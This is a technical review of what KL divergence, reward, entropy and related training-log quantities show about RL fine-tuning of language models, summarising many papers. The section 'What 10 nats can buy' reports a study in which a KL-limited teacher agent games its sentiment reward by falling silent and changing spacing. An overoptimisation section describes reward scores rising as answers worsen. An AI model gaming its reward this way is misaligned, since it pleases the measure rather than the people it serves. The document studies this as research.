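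GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't remove the effect. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, without a KL penalty and with rewards of 1 or −1, the gradient from one group is at most a constant times the group's reward standard deviation. This limit is highest when half the rollouts succeed, and it falls slowly at first as the split becomes less even. With one success in eight rollouts, the limit is still 66% of its maximum.

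The experiments in the 2024 paper used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by current standards, on seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with low average reward and almost no variation in reward. Two of these were NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a text, and ToTTo, which asks for a description of a table. Before fine-tuning, the models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so nearly all their outputs scored equally badly. Razin and colleagues correlated the standard deviation of each prompt's reward before training with how much training changed its average reward. On these two datasets, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.46 for reinforcement learning, and 0.05 and 0.16 for supervised training.

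Those correlations could arise just because the models rarely sampled a good answer. To rule this out, the same paper used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. Each network first learned to spread its probability over several labels per example. The reward then favoured a single label, which for some examples was not one the network had learned. On these examples, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time even with exact gradients, while supervised training succeeded quickly.

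For a simple linear model, the paper proves that as s shrinks, the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/s², while the time supervised training needs grows no faster than log(1/s). When s falls from 0.1 to 0.001, 1/s² increases 10,000-fold and log(1/s) only threefold.

A little supervised training before reinforcement learning raised the reward on the three affected datasets, but higher learning rates, a different sampling temperature and an entropy bonus did not. On NarrativeQA, after supervised training with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full supervised training. This fits the earlier observation that "mid-training" often has to raise the pass rate before reinforcement learning can start.

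The reward function can also cause low variance. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied RLHF, where a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give them nearly equal scores. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. They also trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models, using another, high-quality reward model as the ground truth. One ranked answers perfectly but had a variance of only 0.111. Training with it improved the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models, which had variances of up to 0.630. For the first couple of epochs, training with some of the less accurate models improved the true reward more than training on the true reward itself.

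After one epoch, the correlation between variance and the gain in reward was 0.98 for the reward used in training and 0.83 for the true reward. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to have low variance. Higher variance isn't always better, because with an inaccurate reward model the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. But the experiment shows that updates can be small because the reward barely separates the answers the policy writes, even when better answers exist and the reward model ranks them correctly.

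### Small steps that the trainer chose

A small divergence can come from a low learning rate rather than from convergence. Under plain gradient descent, lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak cuts the step divergence to a hundredth, even if the gradient is as large as before. Dividing the logged divergence by the squared learning rate removes this effect.

Clipping can also make steps smaller, but only after the first gradient step on a batch. The share of clipped tokens shows whether this effect is large enough to matter.

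A policy that has lost its variety also changes little, because it writes almost the same answer to a prompt every time and the rewards in the group are almost always equal, whether that answer is right or wrong. Its pass rate over many attempts may be 0 on a problem that the starting model solved 5% of the time.

In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish natural convergence from premature convergence, where training stops making progress although a different algorithm could reach a better policy. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with three combinations of reward scale and KL penalty. The stronger the reward was relative to the penalty, the earlier accuracy levelled off, so when accuracy plateaus depends partly on these settings. The combination with the weakest relative reward levelled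 off last but also ended with the lowest accuracy.

Their remedy divides a fixed total reward among the correct rollouts for each prompt, so each success earns a smaller reward as successes become more common. It raised scores by up to 10 points on AIME and 12.5 on AMC, another mathematics competition. Whatever explains these gains, the ordinary runs had stopped short of what the same model could reach, a shortfall that can't be detected from the step divergence of a single run.

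### Telemetry from a looped model

A model's distance from its starting point can show whether training ever began to take effect. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) trained a looped language model, which passes its input through the same block of layers several times. They ran reinforcement learning on it in six configurations, with eight rollouts per prompt and 32 prompts per step. Two of the runs used a learning rate of 0.00001 for 140 steps.

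| | GSM8K run | MATH run |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate in the first 20 steps | about 30% | about 77% |
| KL divergence from the start, first 20 steps | 0.013 | below 0.001 |
| KL divergence from the start, last 20 steps | 0.084 | 0.003 |
| Gradient norm, first and last 20 steps | 0.58 and 0.64 | 0.12 and 0.11 |
| Accuracy before and after | 35.3% and 47.3% | 55.7% and 55.2% |

By the end of training, the GSM8K model was 28 times as far from its starting point as the MATH model. The gap was already visible in the first 20 steps, long before anyone would normally run a full evaluation. Marchenko and colleagues recommend both quantities as an early check that takes little compute.

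They attribute the stalled run to its high pass rate, which would have made many groups uniform. How many depends on how the pass rate varied between prompts. If every prompt had a pass rate of 0.77, only 12% of groups would be uniform. If 70% of the prompts had a pass rate of 0.99 and the rest 0.26, the average would still be 0.77, but 67% of groups would be uniform. The two runs also started from different checkpoints, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

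The other four runs used a learning rate ten times lower. After 94 to 421 steps, their KL divergence from the starting model was still about 0.0002, whatever the task or checkpoint. One of these runs trained the weaker checkpoint on MATH, where it had plenty left to learn. Its divergence stayed small because the learning rate was too low, so the run didn't test whether the model could learn the task.

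Only one of the six runs succeeded, so the study can't establish a general threshold. A KL of 0.084 would also represent a very different amount of change per token than per answer. The result supports the more modest conclusion that if a policy has hardly left its starting point, training probably hasn't changed its abilities much, but a large distance doesn't guarantee an improvement.

### Stalling at a measurable distance from the target

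With a 0/1 reward, nobody knows how good the best reachable policy is, so it is hard to prove that a run stopped too early. In on-policy distillation, the target is a teacher model, so the remaining distance can be measured. The student model writes answers, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at each position. The loss, KL(student‖teacher), is zero when the two match.

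Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, compared two kinds of teacher over 200 updates. Some were copies of the student with further reinforcement learning, and others were larger models. The loss fell by 96.2% on average with the first kind and by 25.1% with the second. Four of the runs show the contrast:

| Student | Teacher | Loss at start and lowest | Accuracy gap closed | Change in weights |
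|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Same model after RL | 0.120 and 0.001 | 77.4% | 0.032% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 0.136 and 0.081 | 13.0% | 0.063% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Same model after RL | 0.455 and 0.017 | 70.7% | 0.098% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.136 and 0.089 | 15.6% | 0.050% |

The size of the weight change doesn't separate successful runs from stalled ones. Qwen3-4B's weights moved twice as far with the larger teacher as with the teacher it nearly matched, while R1-Distill-1.5B's moved half as far.

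A small gradient doesn't separate them either, because the gradient shrinks both when the student reaches the teacher and when it gets stuck. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare the gradient with the loss that remains, using

μ = ‖g‖² / (2 × loss),

where g is the gradient. Suppose the loss is bowl-shaped, ½λd² at distance d from the bottom. The gradient is then λd, and μ equals λ at every distance. A student approaching its target would have a shrinking gradient but a steady μ, so a sharp drop in μ while much of the loss remains suggests a stall. With the larger teachers, μ fell about tenfold while more than 60% of the loss remained.

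However, the logged gradient includes sampling noise, so part of the drop in μ may be a drop in noise. When Zhao and colleagues used separate samples to remove the noise, the squared gradient still declined in mathematics, but for the Qwen3-14B teacher it stayed roughly stable after step 20. The student may also be unable to imitate a larger model any better, in which case it has converged to the best match it can achieve. The experiments show that training can level off far from its target, but not that a better result was possible.

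### Movement on a plateau

A nonzero step divergence also doesn't show that the policy is still learning. At a fixed learning rate, gradient noise keeps the divergence above zero after the average reward has stopped rising.

In the earlier example with 1,000 irrelevant choices of wording, suppose the pass rate is 0.99, the learning rate is 1 and the baseline equals the pass rate. With 1,000 rollouts per step, the expected movement in wording is 0.00031 nats, while the movement towards correct answers is 0.0000005 nats. More than 99.8% of the step divergence is therefore noise. Adam makes this harder to notice, because its steps stay about the same size even if all the gradients slowly shrink by a factor of ten.

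In the looped model's GSM8K run, accuracy rose from 46.8% at step 100 to 47.3% at step 140, a change smaller than the test's standard error. Yet the gradient norm was slightly higher over the last 20 steps than at the start.

A policy can keep changing without losing reward because many different policies earn the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five possible answers, to which the base model assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three are correct. Infinitely many policies write only those three, and all of them have a pass rate of 1, whether they use all three answers or always write the same one. Moving from probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 on the correct answers to writing only the first gives a KL(new‖old) of 1.61 nats and no change in reward.

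With a group baseline, a policy that always succeeds would not drift, because all answers in each group would get the same reward. But a policy stuck at a lower pass rate, such as 70%, can drift. Groups with both correct and incorrect answers keep producing noisy updates, which shift probability among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones without changing the pass rate.

A penalty of β times KL(policy‖start) breaks the tie because, when β is very small, the optimal policy is the starting model restricted to its correct answers. In the five-answer example, that policy has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the starting model, compared with 2.30 nats for a policy that always writes the first answer.

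This only works if the network can represent the restricted policy. Dymetman tests a case where it can't, using sequences of three tokens that count as correct if the first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token by looking only at the one before, so it can't directly copy the first token into the last place. At 1/β = 5, the best policy he found put 97% of its probability on three correct sequences. At 1/β = 10, it put 97% on just one. Both policies are almost always correct, yet they differ by at least 0.34 nats. Dymetman presents the extension to real language models as a qualitative prediction, not a proof.

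A measure that takes the reward into account can help separate progress from drift. Jia and colleagues take the rollouts with the highest and lowest advantage in each group and compute how much the update raised the log-probability of the higher one relative to the lower one. Changes unrelated to the reward should largely cancel in this difference over many groups. But they measure it on the rollouts that produced the update, where even a random reward would give a positive value, since the update makes whatever was rewarded more likely. Measuring it on fresh rollouts avoids this problem.

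### Reading the divergence alongside the reward

A trainer can narrow down the explanation by comparing the step divergence with the average reward on held-out prompts, which the model never trains on. "Small" and "large" here are relative to earlier steps of the same run at the same learning rate.

| Step divergence | Held-out reward | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Rising | Successive updates point the same way, so small steps add up | See whether distance from the start is growing steadily, and continue training |
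| Small | Flat | The model has mastered its prompts, almost never solves them, or has lost variety; or the learning rate is too low | Count all-correct and all-wrong groups separately; if many groups are mixed, try a higher learning rate on a copy |
| Large | Rising | The reward is driving real progress, possibly alongside much irrelevant change | Compare the gradients of two half-batches, and test abilities outside the training task |
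| Large | Flat | Noise, drift among equally good policies, a faulty reward, or a mismatch between engines | Take a step with the learning rate at zero, then try a lower rate; compare training reward with held-out reward |

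## Do the steps add up to what was learned?

A training run contains hundreds or thousands of updates, and the log records a step divergence for each. KL divergences don't add up along a path, so the sum of these values doesn't give the distance from the start, which is the KL divergence between the current policy and the one training began from. Two runs with the same sum can end at very different distances from the start.

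### Sums and end points

The Fisher approximation, ½ δᵀFδ, behaves like the square of a length. Two equal steps in the same direction cover twice the length of one, so together they move the policy four times as many nats from its starting point as one step does.

Take 100 steps of 0.001 nats each, and suppose the Fisher matrix F stays the same throughout.

| Directions of the steps | Sum of step divergences | Distance from the start |
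|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.1 nats | 10 nats |
| Independent of each other | 0.1 nats | about 0.1 nats |
| Every second step undoes the one before | 0.1 nats | 0 |

When all the steps align, the total weight change is 100 times a single step, so the divergence is 100² × 0.001 = 10 nats. Over a 10,000-token answer, that is only 0.001 nats per token, so the small-change approximation may still hold.

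The two-outcome policy shows the same effect. Starting from p = 0.5, ten average steps with the true reward raised the pass rate to 0.87. The divergences of those steps add up to about 0.04 nats, while KL(policy‖start) is 0.31 nats. With a coin toss as the reward, the divergences of ten steps typically add up to 0.07 nats, and the policy ends about 0.07 nats from the start. The coin-toss reward therefore gives a sum almost twice as large as the true reward does, even though it leaves the policy less than a quarter as far from the start.

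For steps of any size, an exact formula relates three policies:

KL(end‖start) = KL(end‖middle) + KL(middle‖start) + Σ (π_end − π_middle) log(π_middle/π_start),

where the sum runs over all answers. The last term is positive when the second step continues in the direction of the first. In the earlier example where the pass rate rose from 0.01 to 0.5 and then to 0.99, the two values of KL(new‖old) were 1.61 and 0.64 nats, which add up to 2.25. The distance from 0.01 to 0.99 is 4.50 nats, because the last term contributes another 2.25.

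### The alignment factor

Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, derive the corresponding formula for any number of steps. Their subject is the fine-tuning of vision models, and their KL divergence compares distributions over weights, not policies. They represent the model at each step by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, centred on the current weights. The Fisher matrix of the pretrained model, F₀, sets its width and never changes, so the divergence depends only on how far the centre has moved. After T updates δ₀, δ₁, …, it is exactly

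KL(final‖start) = Σₜ ½ δₜᵀF₀δₜ + Σ δₜᵀF₀δₛ,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of steps with s earlier than t. The first sum adds up the steps, and the second measures how far they agree in direction. Dividing the whole by the first sum gives the alignment factor:

κ = (Σδₜ)ᵀF₀(Σδₜ) / Σ(δₜᵀF₀δₜ).

It lies between 0 and T. In the 100-step example, it is 100 for aligned steps, about 1 for independent steps and 0 for steps that cancel.

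For a language model's policy, this formula is an approximation that works while F changes little. A trainer can still calculate a similar ratio by dividing the measured distance from the start by the sum of the step divergences, with both in nats per answer and in the same direction. The ratio is about 8 for the ten steps with the true reward and about 1 for the coin toss. A mismatch between the generation and training engines would lower the ratio, because it adds the false floor to every step's divergence but only once to the final distance.

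Rostami and colleagues fine-tuned a vision model for 600 steps with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and found that neighbouring updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to 0.89. They conclude that κ is above 1 in practice. But at the usual setting, Adam's running average gives neighbouring updates a correlation of 0.9 even if the gradients are unrelated. Over 100 steps, this correlation alone makes κ about 17, and step divergences that sum to 0.1 nats would then leave the policy 1.7 nats from its start.

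Adam's averaging raises κ until it levels off at about 19, however long the run. A consistent signal makes κ grow in proportion to the number of steps, so calculating κ over increasingly long stretches of training can distinguish the two effects. However, a κ that keeps growing shows only that the updates agree with each other, which they would also do under a faulty reward.

### Distance from the start and forgetting

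A policy can move far from its starting point without learning much, but it may have forgotten something. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this distance predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming.

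The GRPO models kept nearly all of their old abilities as their accuracy on the new task rose, while the supervised models reached similar accuracy only by losing much of theirs. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised training came with a large loss of other abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL(start‖policy), measured on prompts from the new task, predicted the amount of forgetting under both methods. To compare it with other candidate predictors, they used a network small enough to train to convergence many times. They first trained it on a digit task and clothing recognition together, then on the digit task alone. In the digit task, any even digit counts as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different policies can achieve perfect accuracy. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table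 shows R², the share of the variation in forgetting explained by a quadratic fit.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(start‖policy) | 0.96 |
| KL(policy‖start) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Squared differences in output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Changes in the network's internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Changes in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

One of the weight measures used the Fisher matrix but reached only 0.58. This is consistent with the link between the Fisher matrix and KL divergence, because that link is an approximation that holds only for small changes, and Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the matrix on inputs from the old task.

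For the language models, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unexplained variance to noise in their estimates. The evidence that KL predicts forgetting better than the alternatives therefore comes mainly from the small network. Even there, the gap between the two directions of KL is too small to give much reason for choosing one over the other.

Experiments on the small network also gave evidence that distance from the original model is more than a correlate of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which perfect labelling of the digits was closest to the original model and used it for supervised training. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. Where the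 policy ends up therefore seems to matter more than which algorithm trained it.

Reinforcement learning might stay closer to the starting model because it trains on the model's own answers or because it also learns from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing four methods on the chemistry task. A method that used only the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that used right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved like supervised training, so the difference came from training on the model's own answers.

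They also offer a proof that policy gradients converge to the perfect policy with the smallest KL(policy‖start), which is the opposite direction from their best predictor. The proof treats training as alternately restricting the policy to its correct answers and fitting the network to the result, which an ordinary gradient step doesn't do. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, each answer has its own logit, and all other answers are wrong. An average step raises the two logits by 0.18α and 0.06α, where α is the learning rate. This increases the ratio between the two probabilities, whereas the closest perfect policy would keep it at three to one.

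Later work limits how far the result extends. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on forgetting that uses the divergence on the old task's prompts, and argues that controlling the divergence on the new task is enough only if the two tasks' data are similar. A model could change little on mathematics prompts and still change a great deal on translation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which also studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, states that the divergence between outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting. It found that reinforcement learning damaged fewer of the attention-head circuits behind earlier abilities than supervised training did, but learned the new task more slowly.

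The same distance can also come with a larger drop in performance for one model than for another. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models of several sizes for safety and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K. The models' safety and helpfulness scores fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, but the larger models' scores fell less.

The shape of the starting policy may matter too. In a simplified model with bell-shaped distributions, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised training could forget less than reinforcement learning if the starting policy had a single peak. When the starting policy had several peaks, which the paper describes as closer to real language models, reinforcement learning preserved old behaviour better.

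### Adapter rank and drift

If a small LoRA adapter can hold everything the policy learns from the reward, a larger one may let the policy drift further without learning more. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on GSM8K for 300 steps with ranks from 4 to 128. KL(policy‖start) grew with rank in all three, and was about ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below.

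Accuracy hardly followed. These are the results without a KL penalty, in percent:

| Model | GSM8K, rank 4 and 128 | MATH-500, rank 4 and 128 | GPQA, rank 4 and 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.0 and 77.6 | 67.6 and 65.0 | 35.4 and 32.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B-it | 48.2 and 52.3 | 33.8 and 32.6 | 29.3 and 27.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 68.2 and 68.0 | 43.6 and 42.4 | 26.8 and 26.3 |

Only Gemma gained noticeably on GSM8K, and with a KL penalty its accuracy fell from 48.6% to 46.4% between the same two ranks. On MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, all three models scored slightly lower at rank 128 than at rank 4. These differences are small, and the scores at the ranks in between don't follow the pattern (Llama's best GPQA score came at rank 32), so they are only weak evidence that extra drift causes forgetting.

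Rottman and colleagues also compared rank-16 adapters with full fine-tuning on Gemma. Full fine-tuning moved the policy about ten times as far as the adapters did, with or without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the reward from full fine-tuning fell to zero, while the reward from the adapters stayed just below 4 whether or not the penalty was used. (The reward also included points for format.) They suggest that low rank itself restrains the policy, and support this with an upper bound on the divergence that grows with rank. They derived the bound for a single-layer classifier and present it as an intuition.

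The experiment's more secure finding is that, at a given learning rate, rank can change the distance from the start tenfold with little effect on accuracy. It doesn't show that full fine-tuning must drift as far as it did here, because Rottman and colleagues used only one learning rate and one random seed. When Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate separately for each condition, full fine-tuning and rank-1 adapters performed equally well.

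### Reward gained per nat

If distance is a drawback, one can judge a run by how much reward it gained per nat of distance. Best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and only the one a reward model scores highest is kept, is a useful baseline because it requires no training and its distance is easy to calculate.

Suppose no two answers ever have the same score, and let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n picks that answer only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n samples could be the winner, so the ratio of the new probability to the old is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over winning answers. The average of log u for a winner is −1/n, so

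KL(best-of-n‖base) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

When scores can tie, the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. With a 0/1 reward and a probability p = 0.5 that a sample scores 1, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 nats for n = 64.

If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gains are as follows:

| n | KL(best-of-n‖base), nats | Average gain in reward | Gain per nat |
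|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.62σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 0.96σ |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34σ | 0.74σ |

The gain per nat falls by more than half, although the method is the same and the scores are perfectly accurate. It is therefore misleading for comparing runs that ended at different distances, because it favours the run that moved less. Dividing the gain by the square root of the divergence is fairer here and gives about 1.3σ in all three rows.

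The square root follows from a general limit. Let K be KL(policy‖base). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that for rewards with a bell-curve distribution and any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

For n = 64, this limit is 2.52σ, so best-of-n comes close to it.

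With a 0/1 reward, we can measure efficiency more directly by comparing the policy's KL divergence from the start with the minimum needed for its change in pass rate. Raising a prompt's pass rate from 0.25 to 0.75 requires a KL(policy‖start) of at least 0.55 nats, the divergence between the two pass rates. If a trained policy is 5 nats away, the change in pass rate accounts for 11% of that distance. The rest may still have been useful, since the model may have needed a longer or different way of solving the problem to succeed more often.

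### Overoptimisation

These calculations assume that the reward is accurate. The reward models used in RLHF are imperfect, so the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Aouad and colleagues describe how Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its preference labels and optimised policies against those. The gold reward at first rose like the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, then fell as the divergence kept growing.

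Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad and colleagues propose one. They model the reward data as M comparisons between pairs of answers, and let q be the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2qM)}).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 nats to the useful distance. The proof bounds the possible gain but doesn't by itself imply a decline.

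Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which they trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward. But they used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of answers, not gradient training, which may gain less reward per nat of KL distance. Lambert notes that how far a run moves in KL distance depends on the training method.

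The best distance also depends on the quality of the reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a softer form of best-of-n that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer. Stronger selection is better if the reward model is exact, but if it has errors, an intermediate strength best balances a higher score against greater exposure to those errors.

Model size makes a universal limit even harder to set. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries. With a KL penalty, the largest model stayed stable while moving only a small distance, and they conclude that suitable KL budgets vary with model size. When they rewarded high entropy instead of penalising distance, the middle-sized model overoptimised at learning rates where the other two trained stably. They ran each setting only once,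 so chance may explain part of this pattern.

### What 10 nats can buy

A policy kept close to its starting point can still behave very differently from it. Making an outcome of probability p certain requires a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats, so a policy 10 nats from the original can always do something that the original did once in 22,000 conversations.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) tested what an agent would do with such a budget. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the open model Mixtral played the student. Mixtral was also the agent's starting policy. The reward was a second model's rating of how positive the student's replies sounded. Cohen and colleagues built the agent so that KL(agent‖Mixtral) over a whole 256-token episode could never exceed a fixed budget of 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

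With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the rating model rated the empty reply as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little more of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded turns into the episode. With 10 nats, it could not guarantee silence, but it used almost the whole budget to make silence more likely.

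GPT-3.5-turbo judged which of two conversations had the better teacher behaviour. It chose the original model over the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. It chose the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent in 82.3%.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. So although the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral, it was probably further from the human writing that Mixtral imitates. This is possible because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. If the agent sometimes does something a person would never do, and the model gives it a small probability, KL(agent‖person) is infinite even though the model can be close to both.

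They also prove a more general result for an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data. After an event the predictor has never seen, some policy can earn almost the maximum reward with a KL divergence limited mainly by the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the goal. The experiment supports only part of this argument, because it shows that adopting simple behaviour requires little KL divergence but not that the best-rewarded behaviour is generally simple.

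Averages can make such a change look even smaller. A divergence of 10 nats over 256 tokens is 0.04 nats per token. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without raising the limit on total divergence, the divergence per token fell, but empty messages stayed about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and became more frequent with a limit of 20. They therefore recommend tracking the divergence over the whole episode. Averaging over prompts can also hide a change. If a policy diverged by 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand and stayed the same on the rest, its average divergence would be 0.01 nats, so a trainer would need to check the largest values as well as the mean.

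## What do the other measures in a training log show?

Training software also records numbers other than divergences. For GRPO, von Csefalvay lists the average reward and its spread, the policy's entropy, the share of clipped tokens and the length of the answers. All of them can change for reasons unrelated to what the reward taught the model.

### Reward on training and held-out prompts

Training reward is the average reward over a batch of B rollouts, (r₁ + … + r_B)/B. It rises when the policy improves, but also when a batch contains easier prompts or the policy overfits the training problems.

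*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, making one, two or four updates per batch. More updates gave higher training rewards, but average accuracy on held-out mathematics rose by less than 1%, and the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell.

Held-out reward is the same average over n problems that training never uses. It comes closest to measuring ability, but small test sets make it noisy. With one attempt per problem, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 9 percentage points for the 30 problems of one year's AIME at p = 0.5. Picking the checkpoint with the best score biases that score upward. Among ten equally good checkpoints with independent errors of 3 points each, the one with the highest score will look about 4.6 points better than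 it is, on average.

### Why policy gradients reduce entropy

At each position in an answer, the entropy of the next token is

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

summed over every token a in the vocabulary. Logs usually give the average over positions, which, like a divergence per token, doesn't reflect the length of the answer.

Trainers watch entropy because a policy has to try different answers to discover better ones. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that connect reasoning steps, such as "because" and "however", and where models checked their own work or produced rare solutions.

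Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, explain why training tends to reduce entropy. A policy gradient moves the weights along the average of A ∇ log π, where A is the advantage. The gradient of the entropy is minus the average of L ∇ log π, where L is a token's log-probability minus the average log-probability at that position. For a small step, the change in entropy is the learning rate α times the inner product of the two gradients. If every token had its own logit, this would be

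ΔH ≈ −α · mean of π(a) A(a) L(a),

averaged over tokens sampled from the policy. Entropy falls if the likelier tokens have the higher advantages, and it can rise if unlikely tokens do better.

Suppose there are three possible tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only one leads to a correct answer. If it is the most likely token, entropy falls by 0.099α nats. If it is the second or third, entropy rises by 0.066α or 0.032α. If the policy were well calibrated, each token would be the correct one as often as the policy chooses it, so the average change would be −0.052α. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also predicts that entropy will fall during training, because likely tokens tend to have high advantages.

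*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested the underlying approximation on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained with six reinforcement learning methods. The approximation correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases from the change in logits between checkpoints. But the logit changes were measured, so this result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the entropy from the rewards.

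Entropy falls faster when training makes several updates on the same batch. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy, while those trained with RLOO, which makes a single update per batch, lost considerably less. They prove that if every token's probability ratio stays within the clipping limits, one step can reduce entropy by at most the lower limit, usually 20%. Ten such steps could still remove 89%, and clipping doesn't strictly keep the ratios within the limits.

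DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets unlikely but successful tokens gain more probability. When Jin and colleagues made only this change to GRPO, entropy rose during training instead of collapsing. A clipping setting can therefore determine whether entropy rises or falls, even if the reward function stays the same.

### How rounding affects entropy

The number format can also reverse the curve. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to BF16 before computing the ratio of new to old probability. For log-probabilities between −4 and −8 (probabilities from about 2% down to 0.03%), neighbouring BF16 values are 1/32 apart, so the computed ratio can be 1.244 or 1.284 but nothing in between. A token with a true ratio of 1.26 may therefore fall above or below DAPO's upper limit of 1.28, depending on how the two log-probabilities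 round.

Rounding errors in the log-probabilities are as often positive as negative, but exponentiating makes the average ratio slightly too high. Petrenko and colleagues argue that tokens therefore reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, which limits how much the probability of unlikely but successful tokens can rise and reduces entropy. They did observe more clipping at the upper limit and less at the lower. But their formula gives an average bias of only about 0.008% in this range, which seems too small to explain the pattern.

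Rounding changed the clipping outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens but had a large effect on training. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps by writing code. With the usual settings, entropy collapsed. When they removed the rounding and trained in FP16 instead of BF16, entropy rose rapidly. Removing the rounding made no measurable difference for RLOO, because it made a single update per batch, which doesn't involve clipping.

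### Learning or lost variety?

In the two-outcome example, ten average steps with the true reward raised the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.87 and lowered the entropy from 1 bit to 0.56 bits. Rewarding only wrong answers would lower the pass rate to 0.13 and give the same entropy. Ten steps with a coin-toss reward typically leave the entropy between 0.88 and 1 bit.

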